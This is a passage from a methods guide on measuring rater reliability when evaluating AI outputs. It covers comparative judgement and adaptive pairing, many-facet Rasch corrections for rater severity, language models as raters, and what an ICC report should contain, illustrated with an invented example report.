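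Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 100 poems that means 500 comparisons, since each involves two poems. They also recommend a *scale separation reliability* of at least 0.8, instead of the usual 0.7. This coefficient is the share of the variance in the estimated strengths not due to estimation error. Like the ICC, it rises when the items are more varied.

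*Adaptive pairing* can also badly inflate it. Software uses earlier results to match items of similar strength, so that comparisons aren't wasted on pairs with an obvious winner. But when two strong poems are compared, one has to win, and the model then gives it a very high score for beating another strong poem. With few comparisons per item, such chance wins push the estimates apart.

Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed an experiment in which examiners compared the same 150 GCSE English essays under both kinds of pairing.

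| Pairing | Comparisons per essay | Standard deviation of estimated strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 14.4 | 4.65 |
| Random | 13.3 | 1.77 |
| All data combined | 31.3 | 1.52 |

The adaptive estimates have a standard deviation of 4.65, about three times the 1.52 for estimates from the combined data. A single comparison provides at most 0.25 units of statistical information, so 14.4 comparisons leave a squared standard error of at least about 0.28. With that error, the scale separation reliability would be 0.99 for the adaptive estimates and 0.88 for the combined ones. The experiment's original analysis found a higher reliability for the adaptive data alone than for all the data together.

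Statistical penalties can pull the estimates back towards the middle. The most common penalty reduced the adaptive standard deviation only to 3.76, but one that Hamilton and Tawn recommend reduced it to 1.91. For most studies, pairing items at random is simpler and avoids the problem.

Comparing items with each other cannot show whether any of them is good enough, because the best of 100 weak poems still ranks first. A study with a pass mark also needs some items whose quality is already known.

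### Correcting scores statistically

If raters have already scored different items, a rater model can adjust for who scored what. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which appeared earlier in connection with hateful comments, is the most common. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, explain how to apply it to AI outputs. For the choice between a score of *k* and the score below it, the model is

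$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step up to score *k*. Suppose a poem has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of picking 4 over 3 are 1.0, which is a probability of 73 per cent. For a strict rater with a severity of 1.0, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability is 38 per cent.

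An analyst would use the model as follows.

1. Check that raters share enough items, as in any partly overlapping design.
2. Estimate all the quantities together. A rater who scores shared items lower than colleagues do gets a high severity, which raises the estimated quality of the items that only this rater scored.
3. Check how well each rater fits. Jiao and colleagues use "mean square" statistics, which should be near 1. A value above about 1.3 means that a rater's scores are more erratic than the model expects. One below about 0.7 means they vary too little, often because the rater stays near the middle of the scale.
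4. Convert each quality estimate into a *fair average*, the score the item would be expected to get from a rater of average severity.

The correction matters most when raters score different items. In a crossed design, such as Huang and colleagues' study of product proposals, the correction does not change the comparison between teams.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries produced by 19 methods. In the raw averages, human-written summaries ranked above those of two models trained with human feedback, but after the correction the human-written ones ranked below both.

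This is a reason to examine the correction as closely as the raw scores. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so differences in their severity should already have largely cancelled out. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each method, because they could not estimate a joint one. Each fit may have its own zero point, which would make the corrected averages hard to compare. The results are more convincing as a check on the raters, since they identify one rater who kept to the middle of the scale.

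Sachdeva and Boudol used the same kind of statistical model to examine nine language models as raters of hateful comments. On a scale based on human ratings, all nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. But 30 of the 90 combinations of language model and question departed significantly from that language model's general severity, so subtracting one number per language model would correct some questions and distort others. The nine agreed well on a question about violence (an alpha of 0.76). However, the steps between its answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a more violent comment, and measuring agreement alone would not have revealed this.

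*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to summary ratings from people and from language models, so the analysis doesn't require both groups to use the scale in the same way.

The standard model also assumes that a rater's severity is the same for every item and constant throughout the study. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes newer versions that relax such assumptions, for example by letting severity drift as a rater works through the items. These versions estimate more quantities, so they generally need more ratings.

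Correcting for severity does not remove private taste. For poem 4 in the first section, the correction changes the scores from raters A, B and C from 2, 4 and 3 to 1.5, 4 and 3.5, which are further apart.

Other models describe differences in taste instead of averaging over them. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* sorts raters into groups with similar perspectives and gives each text a separate score for each group. This approach suits a study of who likes what, but needs enough raters to find the groups.

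### What to report

The details that Koo and Li ask for, such as the software and the form of the ICC, don't tell a reader how a study produced its scores. A full report includes:

- the design: whether every rater scored every item and, if not, how the organiser assigned items to raters
- the form of the ICC: agreement or consistency, one rater or the mean of a stated number, raters treated as random or fixed, and the software
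- the numbers of items and raters in the analysis, after any that the software dropped
- the 95 per cent confidence interval and the method behind it
- the variance components, from which readers can calculate other forms of the ICC
- the spread of scores across items, and each rater's average
- who the raters were, how the organiser recruited and trained them, and whether they discussed their scores

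Describing the ICC in words as well as symbols guards against labeling errors. For example, Sattler and colleagues say their coefficient is for single ratings but label it ICC(2,k), the notation for the mean of k ratings.

Suppose three teachers score 100 poems, with the same variance components as in the example of the fixed budget. A typical report might say only that "inter-rater reliability was moderate (ICC = 0.56)". This invented paragraph reports the same result properly:

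> Three secondary-school English teachers, recruited through a professional association, each scored the same 100 poems for overall quality from 1 to 5. Two AI systems wrote 50 poems each, and the teachers did not know which system wrote which poem. They practised on ten other poems and then worked independently. The poems' average scores had a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.67, and the three teachers' own averages were 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4. A mixed model in R, with teachers as random effects, gave variances of 0.25 for poems, 0.15 for teacher severity and 0.60 for interaction and random error. The consistency ICC was 0.29 for one teacher (95% interval 0.17 to 0.42) and 0.56 for the mean of three (0.38 to 0.69), with intervals from the F distribution. These scores are too noisy to choose between individual poems. System A averaged 0.2 points more than system B, but one teacher scored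 B higher, so it is unclear which system English teachers in general would prefer. No teacher scored a poem twice, so we cannot separate differences in taste from random error.
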